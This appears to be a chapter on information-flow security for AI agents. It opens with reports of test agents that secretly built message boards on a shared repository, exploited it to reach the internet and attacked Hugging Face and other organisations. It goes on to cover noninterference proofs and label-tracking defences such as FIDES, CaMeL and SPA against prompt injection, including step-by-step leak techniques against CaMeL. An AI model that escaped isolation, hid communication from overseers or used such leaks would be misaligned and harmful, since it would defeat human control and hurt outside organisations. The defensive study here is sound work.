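OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package repository, a server that supplies ready-made software components. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had begun leaving files there for one another during training runs in May, using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the repository in early July after an outage, which incidentally wiped the message board, but agents had created another by 8 July.

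*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents could use the message board with the access they already had. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents that built the first board used shared credentials it had given them for installing packages. METR adds that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to write messages on the later board, and that the repository's makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. A diagram of the intended use would have arrows only from the repository to the agents.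 In practice, each agent could also write to the repository, so this single shared node connects every agent to every other. With 1,200 agents, 2,400 edges create more than 1.4 million sender–receiver pairs.

Getting from the repository to the internet did take an attack. The repository had an outside connection for downloading packages, and agents exploited flaws in its software to send their own requests through that connection. The path already existed, and it stayed closed only as long as a shared program worked correctly. OpenAI concluded that denying the agents direct internet access "proved insufficient" because shared services could offer indirect routes. If an operator distrusts agents that are good at finding software flaws, the graph should include an edge wherever only a shared program blocks the path.

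Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude got online without exploiting any flaw and broke into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner had known about the open connection. Anthropic thought that validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

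Anthropic needed more than one search to find all the cases, even after it knew what to look for. It first reviewed about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three incidents. That review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

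### Adding a missing edge to the company's graph

Suppose the company's assistant also saves email attachments to a shared folder, and the payroll system imports any timesheets in that folder. The person who drew the graph didn't know about either. Adding them gives two new edges, from the assistant to the folder and from the folder to payroll.

The search from the inbox now marks the shared folder along with the notes and ticket table, and then marks payroll when it takes the folder from the queue. The inbox can now reach nine components instead of seven, which is every component except the supplier list and the inbox itself.

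Payroll's label changes from (T, H) to (U, H) because its data is still secret but an outsider may now have shaped it. A forged timesheet could change someone's wages. An outsider could already influence the finance dashboard, but only through the nightly job and its five figures a day. Payroll is now a second route to the dashboard, so a reviewer who checked only those five figures would miss anything that arrived through payroll.

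Adding an edge to a graph never reduces reach, so missing edges can only make reach look smaller than it is.

### Finding and closing missing edges

One remedy is to deny connections by default, so that components can communicate only over those someone has approved. The graph then also serves as the list of approved connections. If the company's file server accepted files only from named accounts, the assistant's first attempt to save an attachment would fail, and someone would have to decide whether to add that edge to the graph.

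Both AI companies have moved in this direction. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research systems to approved destinations, and it blocks high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, except through a controlled caching service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. The company now also expects cybersecurity tests to run without internet access unless they need it, and testers to verify the configuration before every test. It had begun hardening its own systems in April, but it acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

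An approved connection can still carry unapproved information. The agents' messages went through the package repository, which was an approved destination. The graph needs an edge in each direction unless software restricts the connection to one.

An inventory of credentials can reveal connections missing from a diagram. Every password, access token or service account that an agent holds is a possible edge to whatever it opens, whether or not the agent has used it. The company could list the assistant's credentials, find one with write access to the shared folder, and check which programs read from that folder. Credentials shared by several agents deserve particular attention because they may let information pass between those agents. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared repository credential from new research workloads. An agent then built the second message board with requests that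 needed no login, so an inventory also has to include services open to anyone on the network.

The operator can also compare the graph with the components' logs. If a log shows information passing between two components and the graph has no matching edge, either the graph is wrong or something is breaking the rules. Takashita's test checks source code in the same way, and fails if the code writes to a destination that the map does not list. At the company, the file server's log would show the assistant's account writing to the shared folder and payroll's account reading from it.

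A fixed graph also makes warnings easier to recognise. In late June a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know of the board or grasp its importance. If the rule had been that any message between isolated agents is a violation, nobody would have needed to judge how serious the board looked.

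Logs record only the connections that components have used and that someone thought to monitor. If payroll imports from the shared folder once a month, three weeks of logs could miss it. A logged connection that is missing from the graph proves that the graph is incomplete or that a component has broken the rules, but finding no such connection does not prove that the graph is complete.

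## Noninterference and what an absent path proves

If the company's graph is complete, a missing path from one component to another proves, under a few assumptions, that nothing the first does can affect the second. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, and testing alone cannot prove it.

### The original definition

The term "noninterference" comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. This means that, for any sequence of commands, the second group would see exactly the same thing if the first group's commands were deleted.

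Formally, the system is a state machine. Users give commands that change its state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands, out(w, u) the output that user u sees after w, and P_G(w) the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if and only if

out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

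A "user" can also be a program. If a payroll program does not interfere with the company's payment tool, the tool would have made the same payments over the past year even if the payroll program had made no updates.

The equation has to hold for every possible sequence of commands, including sequences nobody has tried. This makes noninterference a strong guarantee that is hard to establish.

### Noninterference for random systems

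A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two outputs does not show that the inputs caused it. The definition for random systems compares probabilities instead. If μ(q) and ν(q) are the probabilities of outcome q under two different inputs, the total variation distance between them is

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|,

where the sum covers all outcomes. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

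*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of probabilistic noninterference. It measures the distance between everything an agent sends out when its context contains one secret and everything it sends out when the context contains another. This distance must be at most δ for every pair of secrets and every surrounding context, whereas exact probabilistic noninterference requires it to be 0. Replacing the secrets with untrusted notes gives the corresponding definition for integrity.

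Suppose the company's bookkeeping agent reads one of two notes, and everything else stays the same:

| Outcome | Probability with note A | Probability with note B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment goes out | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| No payment goes out | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The distance is half of 0.29 + 0.29, which is 0.29. An attacker can therefore raise the chance of a payment by 29 percentage points by replacing note A with note B. The distance also measures how much an observer can learn about the note. If the two notes are equally likely, someone who sees only whether a payment went out can guess the note correctly at most 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

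The table omits the amount and the recipient. Including them could increase the distance but never reduce it, because discarding details cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. This pair of notes alone shows that the agent violates the definition for any δ below 0.29.

### The absent-path proof

Suppose the company worries that someone has tampered with payroll and wants to know whether this could affect payments. Payroll sends information only to the finance dashboard, which sends nothing to any other component. Payroll's reach is therefore just the dashboard. The other nine components, including the payment tool and the shared folder added earlier, are outside it.

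To prove that payroll cannot affect those nine, imagine two runs of the whole deployment. The nine components start in the same states and make the same random choices in both runs, but payroll behaves differently. The proof shows by induction that each of the nine is in the same state in both runs at every step:

1. **Start:** the nine components are in the same states by assumption.
2. **Next step:** suppose their states have matched so far. What each one does next depends on its state, its random choices and the messages it receives. Its state and choices match. Any message must come from another of the nine, because an edge from payroll or the dashboard would have put the recipient inside the reach. The senders' states match, so their messages match too, and the component moves to the same state in both runs.

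The nine components therefore do not differ for any set of random choices, so their probability distributions are identical and the distance is exactly 0.

The proof makes no assumption about how payroll behaves, so it holds even if payroll is buggy or an attacker fully controls it, as long as the edges stay the same. It also treats the assistant and the bookkeeping agent as black boxes, so nobody needs to understand the language models inside them.

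Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a more general result of this kind, known as an unwinding theorem. It reduces a claim about every sequence of actions to three conditions on single steps:

- What an observer gets back from an action depends only on the part of the system the observer can see.
- If two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after the same action.
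- An action by a component that may not influence the observer leaves the observer's view unchanged.

Rushby also connects the theorem to ordinary read and write permissions. If one component can alter a storage location that another can read, the policy must allow information to flow from the first to the second.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the graph has no missing edges. In Rushby's version, an action may use only locations its component is permitted to read, and change only locations its component is permitted to alter. A harmless-looking feature can add an edge that the graph lacks. If payroll deletes each timesheet after importing it, payroll is also writing to the shared folder. If the assistant can list the folder's contents, information can then travel from payroll through the folder, the assistant, the notes and the bookkeeping agent to the payment tool.

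The permission system can also carry information. Rushby discusses Bell and La Padula's model, an influential set of rules for military computers. Two of its sample rules for changing permissions allowed forbidden flows because the model did not count the permission tables as places that could hold information.

The second assumption is that the source cannot affect the random choices of components outside its reach. Suppose payroll and the assistant both draw from the same random number generator, which starts from a fixed seed. An extra payroll update could use up a number and change every later choice the assistant makes.

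Finally, components must not affect one another through timing or shared resources. A large payroll import could slow down a server until one of the assistant's requests times out. One agent's traffic might also slightly change the answers of another agent on the same model server, even if the two exchange no messages, because the server may process their requests together. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists this practice, called batching, among the causes of unreliable model outputs.

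Goguen and Meseguer leave such channels out of their model by assuming that the output function captures everything users learn from the system, though they acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways. An operator concerned about a shared server can add it to the graph as a component, but like OpenAI's package repository, it would then connect every agent that uses it to every other agent that does.

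### Why a path does not prove influence

A path does not prove influence, because reach over-approximates it. If the assistant wrote its notes entirely from the supplier list, the inbox would still have a path to the payment tool, but no email could change a payment. When Goguen and Meseguer proposed their definition, they complained that following potential flows from one component to the next produces many cases that cannot happen but still need analysis. When a path exists, the operator can put a check on it or look for a more detailed argument that the influence stops somewhere along the way.

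### Influence through a gate

Many useful systems deliberately allow influence, but only through particular components. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Plain text arrives on the "red" side, and the "black" side sends messages out to the network. Message bodies must pass through an encryption unit, while headers go through a separate bypass because network switches need to read them. Red must influence black, but only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

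Ordinary noninterference cannot express this rule. Forbidding red from interfering with black also forbids influence through the encryption unit, while permitting the interference lets red send plaintext directly to black. Rushby's solution is intransitive noninterference, in which A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may influence C only through B. The definition follows earlier work by Haigh and Young. Rushby proved a new unwinding theorem for it and checked the proof by computer.

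The company could apply this idea by having an employee confirm all new bank details. The inbox may influence the employee, and the employee may influence the payment tool, but the inbox may not influence the tool directly. Consider four events:

1. Email 1 arrives.
2. The employee confirms some bank details.
3. Email 2 arrives.
4. The payment tool makes a payment.

Ordinary noninterference would delete both emails and require the payment to stay the same. Rushby's definition deletes only the emails that had no permitted route to the payment tool. It works backwards through the events from the payment, starting with a set that contains only that tool. If an event comes from a component that may directly influence a member of the set, the definition keeps the event and adds the component to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the event.

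The procedure deletes email 2 because the inbox may not directly influence the payment tool. It keeps the confirmation, which adds the employee to the set, and then keeps email 1 because the inbox may influence the employee. The system is secure if deleting email 2 does not change the payment, and if the corresponding deletions in every other sequence of events also leave the outcome unchanged.

The definition does not require the gate to work well. Rushby notes that specifying what the gate must do is a separate problem, so an employee who confirms everything without reading it would satisfy the definition. The definition also does not limit a confirmation to the emails it concerns. If 50 emails arrive before the employee confirms one supplier's details, all 50 had a permitted route, and any of them may influence the payment.

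### Why testing cannot establish noninterference

Some security rules apply to one run at a time. For example, a single log can show that a program broke the rule "never write to the network after reading a file". But a log of a payment cannot show whether the payment would have gone out without a particular email. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that whether noninterference permits a run depends on which other runs the system can produce. The paper uses the term "hyperproperty" for requirements like this, which apply to the whole set of possible runs.

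For some strict forms of noninterference, a single pair of runs can reveal a violation. If a system is supposed to look deterministic to an observer, two runs that start out looking the same must stay that way. Engineers can sometimes prove this through self-composition, which combines a program with a copy of itself and checks that the two never visibly diverge. The proof requires an adequate model of how both copies behave. Li and colleagues point out that a tool's code may not provide such a model, because it may not show how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

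With a random agent, even a pair of runs with different results is inconclusive, since the same email might produce a payment on one attempt and none on the next. Testers have to estimate probabilities from many runs. Suppose they give the agent one suspicious email 300 times and it never makes a payment. If the true probability of a payment were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so they can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1%.

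That result applies only to the email and context tested. The attacker chooses the wording, and a differently worded email could still trigger a payment. Better measurement does not remove this problem, because even a perfect estimate of the distance between two fixed output distributions would cover only that pair. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* studies how to make such estimates from samples or from the next-token probabilities that some model providers supply, and warns that those probabilities are often unreliable.

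A result can also stop holding when an operator restricts the system. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the program so that it always outputs the secret bit adds no new behavior, but the output now reveals the secret every time. The absent-path proof does not have this weakness, because it depends on the connections between components and not on how the components behave.

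### Small leaks add up

A bound that looks small for one call can become worthless over many. *SecureClaw* (2026) proves a bound for agents that read summaries of protected values. Imagine two versions of a deployment whose protected values differ. The proof changes the summaries from the first version to the second one at a time. If each change moves the output distribution by at most Δ, then q changes move it by at most

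min(1, q × Δ).

The same argument works when the agent decides what to read next based on what it has already seen. The full theorem adds a separate term for the chance that an attacker guesses one of the system's handles.

With a limit of 0.001 per call, the bound is 0.1 after 100 calls and 1 after 1,000. A bound of 1 holds for any two distributions, so it rules nothing out. The company's assistant reads about 1,000 emails a day, so a limit of 0.001 per email would give no overall guarantee by the end of the first day.

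The actual distance may be smaller than the bound, but it can still be large. Suppose each malicious email has an independent 0.001 chance of triggering a payment and a harmless one has none. After 1,000 malicious emails, the chance of at least one payment is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An absent path gives a distance of exactly 0 per call, so the distance stays 0 over any number of calls.

### A noninterference theorem for agent programs

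The absent-path proof applies only to components with no path between them. If a path exists, proving noninterference requires software that controls what happens along it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A program can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, and run code that the model writes. The language updates the labels at each step, and programs can check them before a sensitive action.

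When a label check fails, the program stops. An untrusted email can therefore affect whether the program finishes, which exact probabilistic noninterference would forbid. Garby and colleagues instead prove a termination-insensitive version, which permits this one kind of influence.

In this definition, the probabilities of a program's final results can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes. Two distributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, that gives every result at least as much probability as both μ and ν do and has a total of at most 1. The theorem states that if two inputs differ only in values an observer cannot see, the distributions of what the observer sees are compatible.

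Suppose the observer sees only trusted values, the two notes are untrusted, and the record of whether a payment went out is labelled trusted. In the original example the program always finishes, so ω would have to assign a probability of at least 0.31 to a payment and at least 0.98 to no payment. These add up to 1.29, which is more than 1, so the distributions are incompatible and the theorem rules this behaviour out.

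Now suppose a label check sometimes stops the program after it reads note B:

| Outcome | Note A | Note B | Minimum for ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment goes out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No payment goes out | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Program does not finish | 0 | 0.29 | none |

The minimum total is now exactly 1, so the distributions are compatible. Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between the finished results is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. Here the distance and the average are both 0.145. Someone who could tell that the program had stopped would see a distance of 0.29.

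This exception matters if an attacker can trigger many runs, since whether each run finishes can reveal up to one bit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, had a retry loop outside its label tracking that allowed this repetition.

The proof uses a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes a placeholder. This version finishes at least as often as the original and gives the same distribution for any two inputs that look alike to the observer. That distribution can therefore serve as ω for both.

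The theorem covers every program in the language that does not use endorsement to relax integrity labels, including agents that generate and run their own code. It also covers influence through choices, such as which tool an agent calls. Costa and colleagues guarantee a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which does not cover that kind of influence.

Garby and colleagues wrote the language's rules, the theorem and its proof in Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. They also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs the agents and to prove that its results have the probabilities the rules prescribe. This second proof assumes that each of the AI model's replies is drawn independently from the probability distribution in the mathematical model. It doesn't cover the code that sends the network request to a real AI model.

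The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, so it does not model outside tools and databases. Developers still have to label sources correctly and add checks before sensitive actions. If a developer labels the company's inbox as trusted, the theorem does not protect against the emails in it.

### When evidence gathered before deployment is not enough

Li and colleagues prove that some kinds of inspection before a component is installed can never justify removing a runtime check. Their example is a mail skill, a reusable add-on with code that always sends an email and written instructions that tell the model how to compose it. The instructions supply a fixed template in a safe version, but in a malicious version they tell the model to copy a password from its context into the email. Both versions have the same code and interface.

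The theorem concerns a review process that decides whether to keep or remove the check at one point where information leaves the system. The process is sound if, whenever it removes a check, the secret can change what leaves at that point by a distance of at most δ. The theorem has two conditions:

- The evidence leads to the same judgement for a safe version and a leaking version.
- An attacker can find a context in which the leaking version exceeds δ once the check is gone.

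If both hold, a sound review process that relies only on that judgement must keep the check for both versions. The process receives the same judgement for both, so it must make the same decision. Removing the check would leave the leak in the malicious version unchecked, which would make the process unsound.

If a review covers only the code and interface, the first condition holds whenever the same code can come with either safe or leaking instructions. Reading the instructions helps only if the reviewer can tell safe ones from leaking ones. An automated reviewer fails if an attacker can change what the instructions mean without changing the features the reviewer extracts. The theorem does not cover approval based on a trusted publisher's identity.

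Li and colleagues prove that a check can be safely removed if neither the code's output nor the inputs it receives depend on the secret. An ordinary library call with fixed arguments can meet both requirements. The mail skill fails the input requirement, because the model writes the message from a context that may contain the password. Inspecting the skill's code cannot rule out this dependence, which would require proving noninterference for the model itself.

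The theorem also doesn't apply when the path is absent, because the second condition is then false. Suppose the company installs the mail skill on its assistant and wants to keep payroll figures out of emails. If the graph is complete and has no path from payroll to the assistant, even the malicious version cannot send those figures. The company can then remove a check that looks only for payroll data, but it still needs a check for other secrets the assistant can read.

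## Tracking labels while an agent runs

The company cannot remove the path from its inbox to its payment tool, because genuine supplier information also travels along it. It can instead use taint tracking, which attaches labels to data and checks them while the agents run, so that some calls go through and others are blocked. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, applies taint tracking to the agent loop.

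### Labels in the agent loop

The software around the model does all the labelling, so nothing the model writes can change a label. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. **Start:** The developer's instructions and the user's task enter the conversation history as trusted and public, (T, L).
2. **Read:** When a tool returns a result, the software joins the result's label to the history's label.
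3. **Ask the model:** The software sends the history to the model and gives the reply the joined label of everything it sent. It can't tell which messages the model relied on, so it assumes that all of them mattered.
4. **Check:** If the reply requests a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the reply's label. The software compares these labels with a policy before it runs the tool.
5. **Store:** The tool's result, and any stored item the tool may have changed, take the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and every stored item the tool may have read.

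The last step carries influence from one agent to another. Here is the false email again, with the labels filled in:

| Event | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant starts work | History: (T, L) |
| It reads the email with the false bank details | History: (T, L) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, L) |
| Its model asks to save a note about the new details | Call and text: (U, L) |
| The policy allows untrusted notes, so the software saves it | Note: (U, L) |
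| Friday: the bookkeeping agent starts work | History: (T, L) |
| It opens the note | History: (U, L) |
| Its model requests a payment to the new account | Call, account and amount: (U, L) |
| The policy requires T for payments | The software refuses the call |

The refusal depended on the notes keeping their labels between Monday and Friday. Nobody had to recognise the email as fraudulent, and rewording it in the note made no difference.

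A note based on a real supplier's email would also carry the label U, and the software would refuse that payment too. A refusal ends the run in the basic algorithm, but in the version Costa and colleagues tested, the software reports the refusal to the model, which can then try something else.

### Trusted actions and authorised readers

FIDES has two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. This policy stopped the payment.

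The second policy covers confidentiality. The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. For example, it may not put a payroll figure in a ticket that support staff can open if only the finance director and the payroll clerk are allowed to read that figure.

Under the reader policy alone, a prompt injection in an email could still trick an agent into sending a message, but only to people already entitled to read that message's contents. The trusted-action policy alone would let an agent send confidential data to an outsider if the request came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. An operator can require both policies for tools that send information out.

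### Hiding data in variables

The simplest version of the method soon becomes impractical, because once an agent reads one untrusted email, it cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the run.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the agent's actions. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the history, the software puts the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks an agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague. The planning model can request a message whose body is the variable, and the software inserts the emails when it runs the tool. The call is trusted because the model chose it without seeing the emails, although the message body is still untrusted.

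To summarise the emails, FIDES uses a quarantined model, a language model that reads untrusted data but cannot call tools and returns only a limited kind of answer. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, with the labels of the data the model read. A malicious email could still make the summary misleading but could not make the planning model call a different tool.

Some tasks depend on the content of the data. For example, an agent that should create a calendar event only if an email proposes a meeting has to check the email for a proposal. The planning model can open the variable holding the email, which makes the model's history untrusted, or it can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which a policy may allow.

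Hiding data protects the choice of tool, but a hidden value can still cause harm. The bookkeeping agent could use the quarantined model to extract an account number from the note, then pass the resulting variable to the payment tool. The call would be trusted because the company asked the agent to pay its invoices, but the account number would belong to the attacker.

The trusted-action policy above would block this payment because one argument is untrusted. The version that Costa and colleagues used for payments in their benchmark would allow it, because that version checks only the label on the call, not the arguments. The company needs a rule for each argument, such as requiring a trusted account number while accepting an untrusted payment reference. The bookkeeping agent could then get account numbers directly from the supplier list, which would add an edge to the graph.

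### Explicit secrecy

For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy. Take one run and fix the sequence of tool calls the agent made. Together, those calls act as a function g that turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. Explicit secrecy requires that if two starting states d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, applying g to each leaves the public data the same:

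d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Noninterference would also cover cases where the agent chooses a different sequence of calls depending on the data it sees. If it would choose g₁ after seeing d₁ and g₂ after seeing d₂, then g₁(d₁) and g₂(d₂) would have to contain the same public data.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary and, if it is above £50,000, closes a public ticket queue with a tool that takes no arguments. Closing the queue has the same effect whatever the salary is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, and the reader policy has no argument to check. But anyone who can see the queue learns whether the salary is above £50,000, which is an implicit flow. Seventeen such yes-or-no choices could convey any whole-pound salary up to £131,071.

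Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding an agent from changing anything public after it reads anything secret. They consider that too restrictive and note that earlier systems for phones and web browsers made the same compromise. Their analysis also assumes a deterministic model and leaves out leaks through timing.

Labels on calls catch some implicit flows that affect integrity. If an email persuades an agent to make a payment, the call is labeled untrusted even if no words from the email appear in it. Labels can't catch an email that persuades the agent not to file a ticket, because there is no call to label or check.

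### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data that agents read. Costa and colleagues used it in 2025 to test FIDES with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that newer models have since overtaken. Averaging the four environments equally gives these completion rates when no attack was present:

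| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic agent, with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

FIDES therefore had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same kind of checks with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1. Even with o1, its rate was still 23 points lower than an unprotected agent's.

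In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attacks that only changed the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular destination, because the policies do not try to prevent them. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the test measures how well the software enforces correct labels and provides little evidence about whether an operator would choose the right ones.

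Many of the failed tasks were ones the policy was meant to stop. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. The file is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment described in it.

### CaMeL and fixed plans

In FIDES, the planning model chooses its next step after each tool result. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead has a privileged model turn the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts information from emails and documents when the program needs it. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking those records.

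Under this design, an email cannot add a step to the program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that it can still supply a harmful value for an existing step. If the company asks an agent to find a supplier's account number in an email and pay the latest invoice, an email with a false account number can redirect the money without containing any instructions.

A fixed program can also let data control which tools run. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks, they gave it a task that involved reading a file and following its instructions precisely. CaMeL's model wrote a loop with a separate instruction for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to run, and two attacks succeeded this way.

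### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. In their first example, an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above some limit. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if the balance is above the limit, because the decision to send depends on a secret. The attacker can get round this with two extra variables, "rich" and "tmp", which both start as true and public:

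| Program step | Balance above the limit | Balance not above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the limit, set tmp to false | tmp becomes false and secret | Skipped: tmp stays true and public |
| If tmp is true, set rich to false | Skipped: rich stays true and public | rich becomes false and stays public |
| If rich is true, email the attacker | The email goes out | No email |

CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, as in Fenton's three-variable example. The variable "rich" therefore stays public even when its value reveals the secret, and the final check allows the email.

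Garby and colleagues' agent language, LLMbda, applies a stricter rule to the conversation history, the part of its state that a program can change. A program that has made a decision based on a secret stops if it then tries to add to a public history. Stopping can itself reveal one bit, the exception their noninterference theorem allows.

The second leak is the retry loop outside CaMeL's label tracking, which lets an attacker learn one such bit per attempt.

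Suppose the balance is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The first attempt triggers a block only if the balance is above 511, and each later attempt tests the middle of whichever half remains. Ten attempts are enough to find the exact balance. CaMeL censors error messages before passing them to the next attempt, but this has no formal guarantee.

### LLMbda on banking tasks

To avoid an untracked retry loop, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. It writes a program, tests it on artificial data and corrects any mistakes before running it on the real tools.

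They tested it in 2026 on AgentDojo's banking environment, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. With three models and three repetitions, there were 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in two. Both used GPT-5.2 and the same pairing of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request.

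Without attacks, the agents completed the following numbers of tasks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, while Randori completed nearly as many as the unchecked version. The comparison somewhat favors Randori because it uses only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Its programs can also mark selected untrusted data as trusted, which allowed the two successful attacks. Removing this ability stopped both attacks, but Randori then completed only 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5.

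The attack results reveal little about what label checks add. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so fixing the program in advance is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairings test the labels. On those, CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 resisted 138 of 141 attacks without any policy checks, which left only three for the checks to stop.

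### SPA and agents that persist across requests

Girrens and Wang point out that an invoice an agent saves during one request can do harm in a later one in two ways. If the planning model reads the invoice, hidden instructions could change its plan. If it doesn't, the agent could still follow the plan and pay an account number that an attacker put in the invoice.

The SPA system separates each saved item into a value, a label and a description. The planning model writes the description before it can see the value, and it bases later plans only on that description. When a plan retrieves the item, the original label comes back with it. If the bookkeeping agent worked this way, SPA would reject Friday's payment plan before running any of its steps.

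SPA can check a whole plan in advance because its planning language allows only a few operations: retrieving a saved item, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. The checker examines both sides of every branch and gives each step the label of the decision that leads to it, so it covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones. Variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, which rules out the program that evaded CaMeL. The planning model gets only one attempt per request and isn't given the reason a plan failed, so there is no automatic retry loop to exploit.

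Girrens and Wang tested SPA in 2026 with a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano. They used AgentDojo and a version of it that splits each task into two to five linked requests:

| Measure | Single requests | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed, with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, no label checks | 0.4% | 0.3% |
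| Attacks that succeeded, with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, mostly because tasks needed to use untrusted data in a protected action. The security benefit is hard to measure because few attacks succeeded without the checks. Two of the attacks recorded as successful with the checks on look like scoring errors, since SPA had already rejected the plan.

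With label checks off, showing saved values to the planning model raised the attack's success rate on linked requests to only 0.6%. Girrens and Wang warn that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed injection, so the low rate does not show that exposing saved data is safe.

### Other systems and deployments in 2026

Some of the task losses are avoidable. A planner that knows the labels and policies can look for steps the policies will allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents such a planner, Prudentia, which completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier systems enforcing the same policies. Another approach is to ignore the labels of inputs that a call did not use. *Sightline* (2026) tests one such method, which let through none of 34 attack calls under a FIDES-style policy.

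In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then labels its context private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. If the instructions had told the agent to change a file instead, FIDES would have blocked the change because the context was untrusted.

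The release treats any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, which is a risky default. If the company forgot to label its inbox tool, every email would pass the integrity check. *APPA* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which unlabelled tools can run but any later check fails if it needs a label that nobody has established.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the server that connects agents to GitHub's data. The server marks content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. Because these labels depend on where the text is stored, the server would presumably mark a public bug report as trusted if an agent copied it into a private repository.

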